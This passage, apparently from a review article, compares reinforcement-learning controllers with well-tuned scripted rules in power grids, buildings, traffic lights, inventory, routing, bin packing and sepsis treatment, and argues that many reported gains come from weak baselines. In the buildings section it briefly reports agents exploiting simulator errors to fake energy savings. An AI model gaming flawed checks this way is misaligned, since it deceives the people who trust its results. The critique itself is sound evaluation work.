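The comparison on bursty traffic will remain unsettled until both the rule and the agents are tested more thoroughly. A fair test of the rule would sweep the target from perhaps 40% to 90% and plot cost against violations, to show the trade-off between them rather than a single point. If PPO has fewer violations than the rule at the same cost, the agent has learned something that adjusting the target cannot provide. The 50,000 steps that trained one agent would cover 208 simulated hours, enough to test 20 targets for ten hours each. A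 fair test of the agents would need longer training, bursts in the training traffic, and several values for the violation penalty.

The agents might still outperform the rule after a sweep, because they also receive the request rate, delays and errors, whereas the rule uses only processor load. A script could use the request rate too. If it divided that rate by 93 and rounded up, it would take the service from one server to three in a single decision when traffic triples.

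### Switching connections in a power grid

Electricity spreads over all the available paths in a grid, so operators cannot send it down a chosen line, but they can change the paths. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Line switching disconnects or reconnects a whole line. Bus splitting rearranges the connections inside a substation, where lines attach to metal bars. If all the lines share one bar, the substation acts as a single node. Moving some of them to a second bar splits the node in two and changes how power flows through the grid. Both methods cost almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive. But the number of combinations is enormous, and operators mostly rely on experience.

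In 2019, the French grid operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions on this problem. The competitions have used RTE's simulator, Grid2Op, since 2020. One track of the 2020 competition has a grid with 35 substations, 59 lines and 66,918 possible rearrangements. A line that stays overloaded for three five-minute steps disconnects. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn until the grid collapses. An opponent program also disconnects lines almost at random.

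A controller that survives only as long as a do-nothing policy scores 0, and one that fails sooner can score as low as −100. Surviving every scenario earns 80 points, and keeping costs low earns up to 20 more.

Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, started from the entry that came second in that track, which contains both a scripted controller and an RL agent. The script works as follows:

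1. Reconnect any disconnected line as soon as the rules allow.
2. If no line carries more than 90% of its limit, do nothing else.
3. Otherwise, simulate each of 208 promising rearrangements one step ahead, and choose the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load.

Lehna and colleagues made two changes to the script, both based on how grid operators work. The first adds 300 rearrangements that hold up well when an important line fails, because operators try to keep a grid stable even if it loses any one line. The second returns substations to their original layout once every line is below 80% of its limit, if a simulation shows an improvement.

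| Controller | Mean score over 30 seeds |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 |
| Older expert system | 26.5 |
| Original script | 38.4 |
| Script with failure check | 41.9 |
| Script with failure check and return to original layout | 48.9 |
| RL agent with both changes | 49.1 |

The two changes raise the script's score by 27%, and two thirds of that gain comes from returning to the normal layout. If Lehna and colleagues had compared their agent with the original script, they would have reported a lead of 10.7 points, but the two changes to the script account for 10.5 of those points. The remaining 0.2 points have a 95% interval of roughly ±2.3. Tuning the original script's thresholds would not have revealed this room for improvement, because the script had no rule for returning to the normal layout.

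The two finalists have a lot in common. The RL agent chooses from the same 508 rearrangements as the script, uses the same rules for reconnecting lines and restoring the layout, and began training as a copy of the script. Lehna and colleagues call it a hybrid. The script searches with a simulator and resembles MPC with a one-step horizon. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether a network can replace that search. In the 2020 competition, the original RL agent beat its script by 52.4 points to 44.7, but it performed poorly in the newer version of Grid2Op, so Lehna and colleagues left it out.

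The agent is faster because its network ranks the possible rearrangements and checks them from the top only until it finds a suitable one, while the script may have to simulate hundreds before each decision. This matters more on a larger grid, where the number of options grows quickly. In one July scenario, the improved script also kept switching back and forth, which would be undesirable in a real substation. The load may have been hovering around the script's 90% threshold. A second, lower threshold below which the script stops intervening might fix this.

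Neither controller is close to operating safely. Both scored below 50 on a scale where 80 means surviving every scenario, and each survived only a few of the 24 week-long scenarios in all 30 runs. Winter was the hardest season for both.

Other successful agents also combine learning with search or rules. Lehna and colleagues report that the 2022 competition was won by an agent based on AlphaZero, a method that looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. Its designers replaced the neural network that usually evaluates positions with a hand-written estimate. Another agent, PowRL, combines RL with hand-written rules and outperformed all earlier agents on the 2020 test data. In their 2025 survey, van der Sar and colleagues describe the rules that closed the gap for the script (activation thresholds, automatic reconnection and a return to the original layout) as standard design choices for RL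 agents.

### Buildings: savings compared with what?

The simplest heating controller is a thermostat that switches the heating on when the temperature falls below a threshold. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (Mason and Grijalva, 2019) calls such hand-set thresholds a naïve approach that RL can improve on. RL often does improve on a badly set thermostat, but a good building engineer would use something better.

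Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, show how much the choice of rule matters. They simulated eight small houses in Morocco and counted a violation whenever any house was outside 20–26 °C. Their scripted baseline was in violation 46.6% of the time, compared with 15.4% for an agent trained with PPO and 37.8% for one trained with SAC. Compared with the baseline, PPO cut violations by 67% and energy use by 2.4%, while SAC cut energy use by 27.6%.

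The script had little chance of doing well. When people are home, it adjusts the heating only below 19.5 °C and the cooling only above 26.5 °C, after a violation has already happened. When nobody is home, it aims for 18 °C or 27 °C, both outside the permitted range. Ziadi and colleagues tuned the agents' settings with an automatic search but report no tuning for the script. They acknowledge that a well-tuned MPC or PID controller would probably reduce the agents' lead. An obvious first step in tuning the script would be to move its thresholds to 20.5 °C and 25.5 °C, though this would use more energy.

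The paper's safety guarantee applies to a different agent from the one that produced the headline result. Ziadi and colleagues retrained PPO with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort and calculated that this agent would keep temperatures within 20–26 °C under the conditions their data cover. They do not report how much energy it used.

Stronger baselines exist, such as the detailed control sequences for commercial buildings in Guideline 36 from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Zhao and colleagues point out that RL studies often use a fixed temperature setting as the baseline instead of these sequences or similar rules. Their own study doesn't test the full guideline either, but it measures how much a good rule can be improved on. The rule they tested cools a chiller's condenser water to 4 °C above the wet-bulb temperature, a measure of how far evaporation can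 cool it. This saved 1.6% of the energy compared with a fixed setting. The RL agent saved 2.9%, as did an exhaustive search over every hour. The agent's solution was practically the best possible and almost the same as the rule.

The largest opportunity was the chilled-water tank from the second section, where the agent beat the tuned rule by 55 dollars a week. Part of that bill depends on the single hour with the highest power use. The agent's peak was 275 kW, barely below the 279 kW of a plant without a tank, while the tuned rule's peak was 209 kW. At the tariff's rate, the higher peak adds about 300 dollars a week to the agent's bill, so the agent must have saved about 350 dollars on the rest by charging the tank when electricity was cheap at midday. Zhao and colleagues did not try a hybrid, but one that let the agent schedule the charging within the rule's power limit might keep much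 of both savings.

The agents also exploited errors in the simulator. Whenever it allowed physically impossible cooling that used no energy, the agent quickly found it and appeared to save energy. Reporting how much of the required cooling each controller failed to deliver exposed these errors immediately.

### A winter test in one house

Real buildings are a harder test, and few researchers have compared two advanced controllers in the same one. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) tested MPC and an RL agent for about a month each in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Both controlled a heat pump by changing the thermostat setting every hour, and the baseline was the thermostat alone.

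| Measure | Thermostat alone | MPC | RL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for weather (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Both controllers save considerable energy compared with the thermostat, but the difference between them is well within chance on either energy measure (p = 0.80 and p = 0.25). A paper that tested only the RL agent could have reported savings of 21% without showing that an established method saves about as much.

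More than half of the agent's savings came from keeping the house colder, which anyone can do by hand. Based on the paper's fitted line for the ordinary thermostat, lowering the indoor temperature from 19.9 °C to 18.3 °C would cut energy use by about 16% on a day that averages 0 °C outside. The occupants reported discomfort three times in the agent's month, and the predicted share of dissatisfied people exceeded the 10% that engineers usually accept. MPC stayed just below that limit. A useful extra baseline would be a thermostat set to the same average temperature as each controller, which takes about a minute to set up.

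The trial has other weaknesses. The controllers ran in different winters, with 23 usable days each, and nobody knows whether the results would hold in another house. The RL agent also resembles MPC, because it plans 24 hours ahead with a simple model of the house, whose parameters it learns from data. By the end, the model wrongly implied that sunshine cools the house, but the agent still saved energy.

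The stronger argument for RL may be that it takes less labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing either controller in a new house would take four days, and that the control work would take another five days for MPC or two for the RL agent. Across thousands of houses, a difference of three days per house would matter more than a few percent of energy. The estimates are rough because they come from the team's experience with these two controllers.

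Mulayim and colleagues list four earlier field tests of RL in homes, totaling 43 days. Three report energy or cost savings of 11% to 32%, all relative to simple baselines. The paper also cites a trial in a commercial test building where a form of MPC saved over 50% and RL saved 48%. As in the Indiana house, the gap between the advanced controllers was small compared with their lead over the baseline.

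### Traffic lights and the max-pressure rule

For a traffic light, a strong scripted controller fits in one sentence: give green to the directions with the longest queues, unless the roads they lead to are also full. The max-pressure rule makes this precise. A phase is a set of movements that can safely have green together, such as north–south traffic, and its pressure is

pressure = Σ (vehicles waiting upstream − vehicles on the road downstream)

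summed over the phase's movements. The rule switches to the phase with the highest pressure, but only after the current one has been green for a minimum time. Under certain conditions, it provably lets as many vehicles through as any controller could. The basic rule has one number to tune, the minimum green time.

*LightSim* (Su and Deng, 2026) presents a fast traffic simulator and uses it to train two RL agents on a single junction. The score is the negative of the queue on the incoming roads, so higher is better. In the first comparison, max-pressure has a minimum green of 5 seconds and scores far worse than lights that change every 30 seconds. Su and Deng also test a minimum of 15 seconds elsewhere in the paper. The second column of scores comes from simulations that add random arrivals and a two-second delay before waiting drivers get going.

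| Controller | Score, idealised traffic | Score, more realistic traffic |
|---|---|---|
| DQN agent | −5.23 | −8.89 |
| PPO agent | −6.89 | −10.96 |
| Max-pressure, 15 s minimum green | −7.90 | −11.27 |
| Fixed 30 s greens | −13.94 | −15.64 |
| Max-pressure, 5 s minimum green | −24.60 | – |

Raising max-pressure's minimum green time from 5 to 15 seconds moves it from last place to just behind the agents. On idealised traffic, DQN beats the 5-second version by 19.4 points, but 16.7 of those are due to the poorly chosen minimum green. In more realistic traffic, DQN still leads the 15-second version by 2.4 points, far more than the variation between its training seeds, so its advantage appears to be real. PPO leads by only 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 1.2, which is not evidence of an advantage.

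The 5-second version fails because every switch wastes seven seconds: three of yellow, two with every light red, and two while drivers start moving. The junction is therefore productive only 42% of the time with 5 seconds of green, compared with 68% with 15 seconds. In realistic traffic, the average delay is 40.7 seconds with the short minimum and 0.5 seconds with the long one. Su and Deng tested only these two values with the standard rule, so another setting, such as 10 or 20 seconds, might work better and narrow DQN's lead further.

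The weak version of max-pressure apparently affects other results in the paper too. When demand equals the junction's capacity, max-pressure's total queue is 5.6 times as large as DQN's, while the queue with fixed 30-second greens is only 2.7 times as large as DQN's. Max-pressure lets about 3,550 vehicles through at all three demand levels in that test, as one would expect if constant switching limits the flow. At 30% above capacity, the fixed lights let more vehicles through than DQN does, 6,070 against 5,769, although their queues are longer.

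One experiment suggests that RL can be useful for tuning a script. Su and Deng took the timing that a DQN agent had settled on, about 20 seconds of green for the busier road and 17.5 for the other, and ran it as a fixed schedule in SUMO, a more detailed simulator that models every car. Average delay was 27.5 seconds, compared with 135.9 seconds when each road got 30 seconds of green. The fixed schedule needs no neural network at the junction. Engineers have had a formula for calculating such timings from traffic volumes since 1958, but Su and Deng did not test it in SUMO. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another of their tables gives the fixed 30-second lights in SUMO a delay of only 8.1 seconds.

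### When the traffic changes

A trained agent may do badly on traffic it has never seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* tests this by comparing a trained agent with actuated signals, whose timings commercial software optimised separately for each test pattern. This is a stronger baseline than fixed green times. The junction is hypothetical, but it has the eight signal phases and safety intervals of a real one.

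One agent trained on a single traffic pattern and another on three. On a pattern that both had seen, they reduced average delay by 11% to 32% compared with the actuated signals, depending on the movement. On a very different pattern, the first agent did worse than the actuated signals for eastbound traffic, both turning left and going straight on. The second still did better for most movements, including the busiest, but slightly worse for two left turns that only 60 vehicles an hour use. Both agents minimise total delay, so longer waits for a few drivers on a quiet approach count for little, and an average over the whole junction would hide them.

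The test on unfamiliar traffic favours the script in one respect, because the software tuned the actuated signals for that pattern. This is fairly realistic, since engineers prepare separate timing plans for different times of day. However, the agents receive the number of vehicles in every lane, while actuated signals only detect whether vehicles are present. Max-pressure could use the same lane counts, along with counts from the roads leading away, and needs no training. The study does not include it, so some of the agents' 11% to 32% advantage may come from better sensors instead of learning.

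### Learning the numbers inside the rule

Max-pressure also lends itself to hybrids. The simplest kind keeps the rule and learns its numbers. Each movement m gets a weight w_m, and the controller compares

pressure = Σ w_m · (vehicles waiting upstream − vehicles on the road downstream)

The controller switches only if the best phase beats the current one by more than a threshold θ. RL or an ordinary search can set the weights and the threshold in a simulator. With eight movements, there are eight weights and one threshold, and an engineer can read, check and override all nine numbers. A large weight on a quiet left turn would protect the drivers that the agents above neglected. The controller cannot anticipate vehicles that have yet to arrive, though a network with more inputs might.

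Su and Deng wrote a version of the threshold by hand. Their variant switches only when the gain in pressure exceeds the time lost by switching, which they calculate from the yellow, all-red and start-up times. On the single junction it did slightly worse than the 15-second version, with an average delay of 1.4 seconds. But on a grid of 16 junctions with realistic traffic, it let through 19,329 vehicles, compared with 15,539 for max-pressure with a 5-second minimum, and did better than every other controller in that test.

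Pressure can also serve as the reward for a learned agent. When Su and Deng rewarded a DQN agent for reducing pressure, its queues were a third smaller than those of an agent rewarded directly for short queues. The likely reason is that pressure accounts for the roads downstream, though this offers little benefit at a single junction. The paper does not report how much the result varies between seeds.

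In a third approach, they trained one network on recorded decisions from max-pressure and from a "green wave" controller, which times successive lights so that a group of cars can pass without stopping. On the 16-junction grid, the network outperformed both controllers, letting through 19,723 vehicles in an hour, 8% more than the green wave, the best script in that comparison. The comparison leaves out Su and Deng's own max-pressure variant, which let through 19,243 vehicles in another test on the same grid with idealised traffic. The network's lead over that variant would be about 2.5%, though the two tests are only roughly comparable because the results for fixed-time lights differ by almost 3% between them.

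## Inventory, routing and packing

For most of the systems described so far, nobody knows the best achievable score, so researchers can only compare one controller with another. Operations research, the mathematics of stock levels, routes and schedules, often supplies a fixed point. On small problems, dynamic programming, the method behind the aircraft advisories of ACAS X, finds the lowest possible cost exactly. Larger problems may still have a simple bound. For example, 1,000 litres of goods need at least ten 100-litre boxes, however cleverly someone packs them. Every controller then has an optimality gap:

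gap = (its cost − lowest possible cost) / lowest possible cost

If a script has a gap of 1%, no agent can beat it by more than about 1%.

### The base-stock rule

Ordering too little stock causes stock-outs, which are the counterpart of constraint violations, while ordering too much adds storage costs. Overstocking prevents nearly all stock-outs, so a fair comparison has to report stock levels too.

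The base-stock rule has one number to tune, the target level S:

order = max(S − position, 0)

The inventory position is the stock on the shelf plus the stock on its way, minus any units owed to waiting customers. Suppose a shop sells 10 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and places an order every morning that arrives three days later. S, the position the shop orders up to, has to cover four days of demand, which averages 40 with a standard deviation of 3·√4 = 6. If a missing unit costs nine times as much per day as an unsold one, the best S is the level that four-day demand stays below 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the time. For normally distributed demand, that is 40 + 1.28 · 6 ≈ 48. With 20 units on the shelf and 22 on the way, the shop orders 6. It runs short on about one day in ten. Raising S to 54 would reduce this to one day in a hundred but require about six more units in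 stock.

A base-stock rule has the lowest possible average cost if customers wait for missing goods (backlogged demand), delivery time is constant and orders carry no fixed charge. The best order then depends only on the shop's inventory position. But *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which only 15% to 23% of customers were willing to delay a purchase. If customers don't wait, the number of lost sales depends on when each delivery arrives. The best order therefore depends on every outstanding delivery separately, and base-stock is no longer optimal. A second, faster supplier causes a similar problem unless the two delivery times differ by exactly one period.

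### A cap on the order

Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues tested the RL algorithm A3C on these harder problems in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (2018). In their lost-sales tests, demand averages 5 units per period, an unsold unit costs 1 per period, and a lost sale costs 4 or 9. The table lists optimality gaps in percent.

| Controller | Penalty 4, delivery in 2 periods | 3 periods | 4 periods | Penalty 9, delivery in 2 periods | 3 periods | 4 periods |
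|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order every period | 19.8 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 68.6 | 57.2 | 50.1 |
| Base-stock | 5.5 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| One-period look-ahead | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| RL agent (A3C) | 3.2 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Two-period look-ahead | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Capped base-stock | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The capped base-stock rule follows base-stock but never orders more than a fixed maximum. With a very high cap, it becomes ordinary base-stock, which is nearly optimal when lost sales are very expensive. With a very high base-stock level S, it orders the same amount every period, which is nearly optimal when deliveries take a very long time. Adjusting the cap and S produces policies between these extremes.

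The agent beats plain base-stock in five of the six settings and cuts the average gap from 6.5% to 4.0%. Adding a cap to base-stock, which takes only one extra parameter, cuts the gap to 0.9%. A paper with plain base-stock as its only baseline, even with S optimised as it was here, would have reported a real gain for learning but missed the larger gain from the cap.

With two suppliers, the agent came within 2% of the optimum, but a capped rule designed for that problem came within about 0.1%. The agent also took far more tuning. The team tried about 250 settings for each problem, around 3,000 runs in all, which cost about $2,500 in computing time. Most of the rules have one to three numbers to set, and optimising them took seconds or minutes.

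The agent did better when deliveries took longer. At the longest delivery times tested, up to ten periods, it beat all three rules still in the comparison. Ordering 5 units every period builds up stock, and ordering 4 loses about a fifth of the sales, so the agent had learned to alternate between 4 and 5. It was most useful here as a source of ideas for a better script. Gijsbrechts and colleagues then wrote a rule that picks 4 or 5 at random with a tuned probability, and it matched the agent. They note that the effect would fade with larger order quantities.

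*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises these results as showing that RL matches strong heuristics only after extensive tuning, but that describes only one algorithm. *Deep Controlled Learning for Inventory Control* (2020) presents an RL method built for inventory problems that stays within 0.1% of the optimum and achieves lower costs than the best heuristics on every test instance. So a learned agent can beat the heuristics here, but not by much. In the six settings above, even a perfect agent would improve on the capped rule by at most 1.5%.

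### Base-stock inside the agent

Known rules can also make an agent easier to train. Usually, a neural network takes the state of the warehouse as input and outputs an order. In *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the network outputs a target stock level instead, and a fixed formula subtracts the current inventory position to get the order. This doesn't rule out any ordering policy, since the network could in principle learn to undo the formula. But it makes sensible behaviour easier to find, because an untrained network no longer places a large order when the warehouse is already full.

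Xie and colleagues tested three training methods on simulated demand, with 10 or 20 short sales histories to learn from. The methods were DDPG, PPO and one that differentiates through the simulator to calculate directly how each weight affects total cost.

| Training method | Setting 1: plain → with target level | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 8.9% → 7.9% | 12.7% → 7.5% | 15.1% → 8.3% |
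| PPO | 5.0% → 3.4% | 19.4% → 10.7% | 16.8% → 10.9% |
| Differentiable simulator | 44.6% → 26.4% | 7.1% → 6.6% | 9.5% → 9.7% |

The figures are gaps to the best policy given the true demand pattern, which is only approximated in the second and third settings. Using the target level helps in eight of nine cases and reduces the tuning needed. In the first setting, PPO needed 32 trials to overtake the differentiable simulator when neither method used the target level, and 7 when both did.

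The test included no scripted baseline, although the first setting was suited to one. The optimal policy there is a base-stock rule with a different level for each time of the month, and a short program could estimate those levels from the same 20 histories. Without that comparison, the table shows that structure helps agents, but not whether training a network was worthwhile.

In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon (2025) trained agents on several classic inventory problems without giving them the demand distribution. They report that the agents matched or beat established heuristics with little tuning. They then built known properties of optimal policies into the network, which made the agent more robust on new data in an example with realistic demand.

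### Trials at three large retailers

Real retailers face seasons, promotions and late deliveries, so no one can compute the optimum. However, three companies have published field results, some much more trustworthy than others.

| Retailer | How the comparison worked | Change in stock | Change in availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10,000 products, assigned at random, 26 weeks | 12% ± 6% fewer units | Revenue: no significant difference |
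| Alibaba | Nearly all products, against a simulation of the old system, one month | 1 day less (imported), 2 days less (domestic) | Stock-outs: no distinguishable difference |
| JD.com | 331 products chosen by managers, matched controls, 30 days | 4.1 days less | In stock 0.5 points more often |

The days in the table are the average time a unit stays in stock. Amazon's trial is the most reliable because it assigned products at random. The control group used the company's production system, a newsvendor rule, which sets a target stock level, much like S above, by balancing the cost of missed sales against the cost of leftovers. The trial therefore compared the agent with current practice, and the agent did better.

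It is less clear whether the agent beats the best available script. In simulation, Madeka and colleagues scored each controller as a percentage of what someone who knew the future would earn. The newsvendor rule scored 65.5 and their agent 79.3. The rule tends to order too much when it covers the whole planning period, so they also tried a simple correction that divides the target by the product's average delivery time and multiplies it by 2.5 weeks, the median for all products. The corrected rule scored 74.3, closing nearly two thirds of the gap, and beat two of the four learned agents. The paper doesn't mention any search for a better value than 2.5, and the field trial did not include the corrected rule, so some of the 12% could come from using a weaker baseline.

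JD.com's offline test had a similar result. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to copy an optimiser's decisions and then improved it with RL. On past data for snack foods, total cost was 3,491 units with the company's existing system, 3,248 with a textbook base-stock formula that assumes gamma-distributed demand, and 3,153 with the network. The formula alone would have achieved about 70% of the network's saving, with less stock and fewer stock-outs than the existing system. The field trial tested only the network against the existing system. The network's products were in stock 2.3 percentage points more often than the matched controls, but the difference was only 0.5 points after adjusting for how both groups had changed since the previous year. The paper gives no error bars for either figure.

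At Alibaba, the size of the gain depended heavily on the comparison. In a pilot in July 2024, the agent cut average time in stock by 9.5 days and the stock-out rate by 0.83 percentage points. But the company had picked products with serious stock problems, which tend to improve anyway. When it rolled the agent out to all imported products in April 2025, the estimated gain was one day. For domestic products it was two days, partly because their old system was more naive, as Xie and colleagues point out. They estimated both figures by simulating the old system with that month's actual delivery times. In field tests of buildings, savings tended to be larger when the baseline was simulated, which is a reason to treat these estimates with some caution. By October 2025, the agent controlled more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. A single script could hardly use the 190 inputs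 the agent uses for each combination, though a forecast followed by a base-stock rule could use many of them.

### Greedy algorithms and independent sets

An independent set is a group of nodes in a network, no two of which are directly connected. Finding the largest one is a standard hard problem, equivalent to choosing as many radio transmitters as possible without any two interfering. A greedy algorithm for it takes a few lines:

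1. Pick the node with the fewest remaining neighbours and add it to the set.
2. Delete that node and its neighbours.
3. Repeat until no nodes remain.

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber proposed a graph neural network, which passes information between connected nodes, for problems of this kind. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi responded with a comment titled *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2022).

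Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, object that the comment singles out one unrepresentative problem. They say greedy algorithms are expected to do well on sparse graphs, where each node has few neighbours, and are not a universal baseline. In a second reply, to a different critic, they add that their networks can beat greedy algorithms on dense graphs, citing their work on graph colouring. Both points may be right, and they limit what the comment proves about neural networks in general, but they don't justify a claim about sparse graphs. A baseline only has to be strong on the problems where a paper claims an advantage, and a greedy algorithm is the first thing a specialist would try on sparse graphs.

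When a solver uses a network to guide a search, it can be hard to tell how much the network contributes. *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (Böther et al., 2022) examined a solver in which a network estimates how likely each node is to belong to a graph's largest independent set, and a tree search tries the most promising nodes first. Hand-written steps shrink the graph beforehand and improve the result afterwards by swapping nodes. Böther and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with random numbers. On graphs of 700 to 800 nodes, the search without the hand-written steps found sets averaging 37.1 nodes with the network and 33.7 with random numbers. With all the hand-written steps switched on, the averages were 44.3 and 44.6, so those steps had made the network redundant. The same test could be run on any hybrid controller with very little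 effort.

### Routing and the time limit

In vehicle routing, a planner must divide customers among vans and order the stops to keep the total distance short. The usual hand-designed baselines are LKH and HGS. LKH starts from a complete route and repeatedly replaces a few links with shorter ones. HGS keeps a collection of good plans, combines pairs of them and improves each result by local search. A learned solver typically builds a route one stop at a time, using a network trained on many random maps.

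Papers on learned routing often report how much longer their routes are than those of LKH or HGS, along with a running time that may be far shorter. These two numbers don't determine which method is better, because LKH and HGS are searches that keep improving their routes for as long as they run. Suppose a network's route is 2% longer than the best known route after one second, while a search's route is 3% longer after one second and 0.1% longer after a minute. The network is better for a courier who needs a new plan at every traffic jam, but the search is better for a depot that plans overnight. A fair comparison plots the gap against time for both methods, on hardware of similar cost, and includes maps with more customers than those used in training. A claim that learned solvers have or haven't caught up with LKH and HGS means little without those curves. When a network only guides one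 of these searches, the random-number test also applies.

### Packing rules written by a language model

In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Best-fit, the standard scripted baseline, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. It has no parameters to tune.

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, searches for better rules by having a language model write short programs, scoring them on sample problems and feeding the best ones back to the model. One of its rules, for bins of size 150 and items between 20 and 100, is a list of eleven if-statements. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what it does. The rule places an item in a bin if that would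 leave at most 7 units free. Otherwise it looks for a bin that would have more than 21 units left over, and opens a new one if necessary. It therefore never leaves a gap of, say, 15 units, which no item is small enough to fill, whereas best-fit often does.

Across 1,000 test sequences of 500 items, the rule used 2.0% fewer bins than best-fit. But with fewer than about 90 items, best-fit did better on average, because the bins the rule holds open never fill up.

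Herrmann and Pallez then replaced the if-statements with a rule that has two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for a useful gap. Thresholds of 5 and 24 saved 2.7% compared with best-fit. On a second item distribution, for which FunSearch had produced a formula that even specialists struggled to interpret, the two-threshold rule saved 3.4% and beat the formula by 0.12%. The margin over the formula is tiny, and the thresholds were the best of many combinations. But all the experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch can need millions of queries to a language model. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing something better than best-fit existed may have helped them find it.

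*Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) reports that FunSearch's rule and a newly evolved one both beat best-fit on a public set of familiar problems. The results differ on unfamiliar problems. In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), Sim, Renau and Hart tested five hand-written rules and five from language models on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. They measured how many bins each rule used beyond the lower bound, which is the total size of the items divided by the bin size.

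| Rule | Excess bins, the kind of problem it was evolved on (5,000 items) | Average excess, all 12 collections |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fit | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| FunSearch's formula | 0.7% | 113.2% |

Best-fit ranked first overall and the list of if-statements came second, while the formula in the table came last on every collection. The if-statements probably did well because bins in some collections hold 100,000 units or more. Thresholds of 7 and 21 rarely matter at that scale, so the if-statements just put each item into the first bin with room, which is a fairly good rule by itself. Sim and colleagues also retuned the numbers in the evolved rules on the original kinds of problem, but this had little effect on the overall results.

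A method designed for one distribution shouldn't be faulted for failing on others, and Herrmann and Pallez's rule also needs new thresholds for each distribution. But the rule's user knows that the thresholds depend on the size of the smallest common item, and can reset them within minutes when that size changes.

The most useful structure in these problems was easy to write down, and it helped both scripts and agents. Researchers should therefore compare an agent that outputs a base-stock level with a base-stock script that uses the same forecasts.

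## Medical treatment: comparing policies from records and simulators

Researchers cannot test a new treatment policy directly on past patients' records, because the records show how each patient fared under the treatment the doctors chose, not how they would have fared under another. Trying an unproven policy on real patients would be unethical, so researchers estimate its value from records or test it on simulated patients.

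### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. A common method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Patient i has a weight w_i, which is a product over all decisions t:

w_i = Π_t [chance that the new policy picks the recorded treatment / chance that clinicians pick it]

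estimated value = Σ w_i·G_i / Σ w_i

Here G_i is the patient's outcome score. Suppose two patients are in the same condition, and clinicians give a drug half of the time in that condition. Over two decisions, patient A gets no drug and survives (+100), while patient B gets the drug twice and dies (−100). The new policy gives the drug only 10% of the time. A's weight is (0.9/0.5)² = 3.24 and B's is (0.1/0.5)² = 0.04, so the new policy's estimated score is (324 − 4)/3.28 ≈ 98, compared with the clinicians' average of 0. If B was sicker in some way that the records leave out, the new policy gets credit for A's better health.

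The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how many patients the estimate effectively depends on. In the example it is 1.02 out of 2. It shrinks quickly as treatment gets longer, because the ratios multiply. If a policy always picks one treatment and clinicians agree with it 80% of the time, they agree on all 18 decisions for only 1.8% of patients. With 50% agreement, this falls to one patient in 262,144, so the records provide less evidence about a policy the more it departs from practice.

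Two other methods are common. The direct method trains a model to predict the outcome of each treatment, so its estimates are only as accurate as the model. A doubly robust estimate combines the model with importance weights, and in theory it is accurate if either the model or the weights are accurate.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained an RL agent to choose the doses. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, with a decision every four hours. The agent earned 100 points if the patient survived for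 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died. They picked one of 500 versions of the agent and tested it on records of 79,073 intensive-care stays at other hospitals. The agent's median value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians.

The gain looks too large when converted into a death rate. In the test records, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. The clinicians' score of 56.9 fits that rate if a reward loses 1% of its value with every four-hour step, a common choice in this field. A surviving patient with a full 72 hours of records would then score 84.3. The agent's score of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died, which better doses of two treatments are unlikely to achieve.

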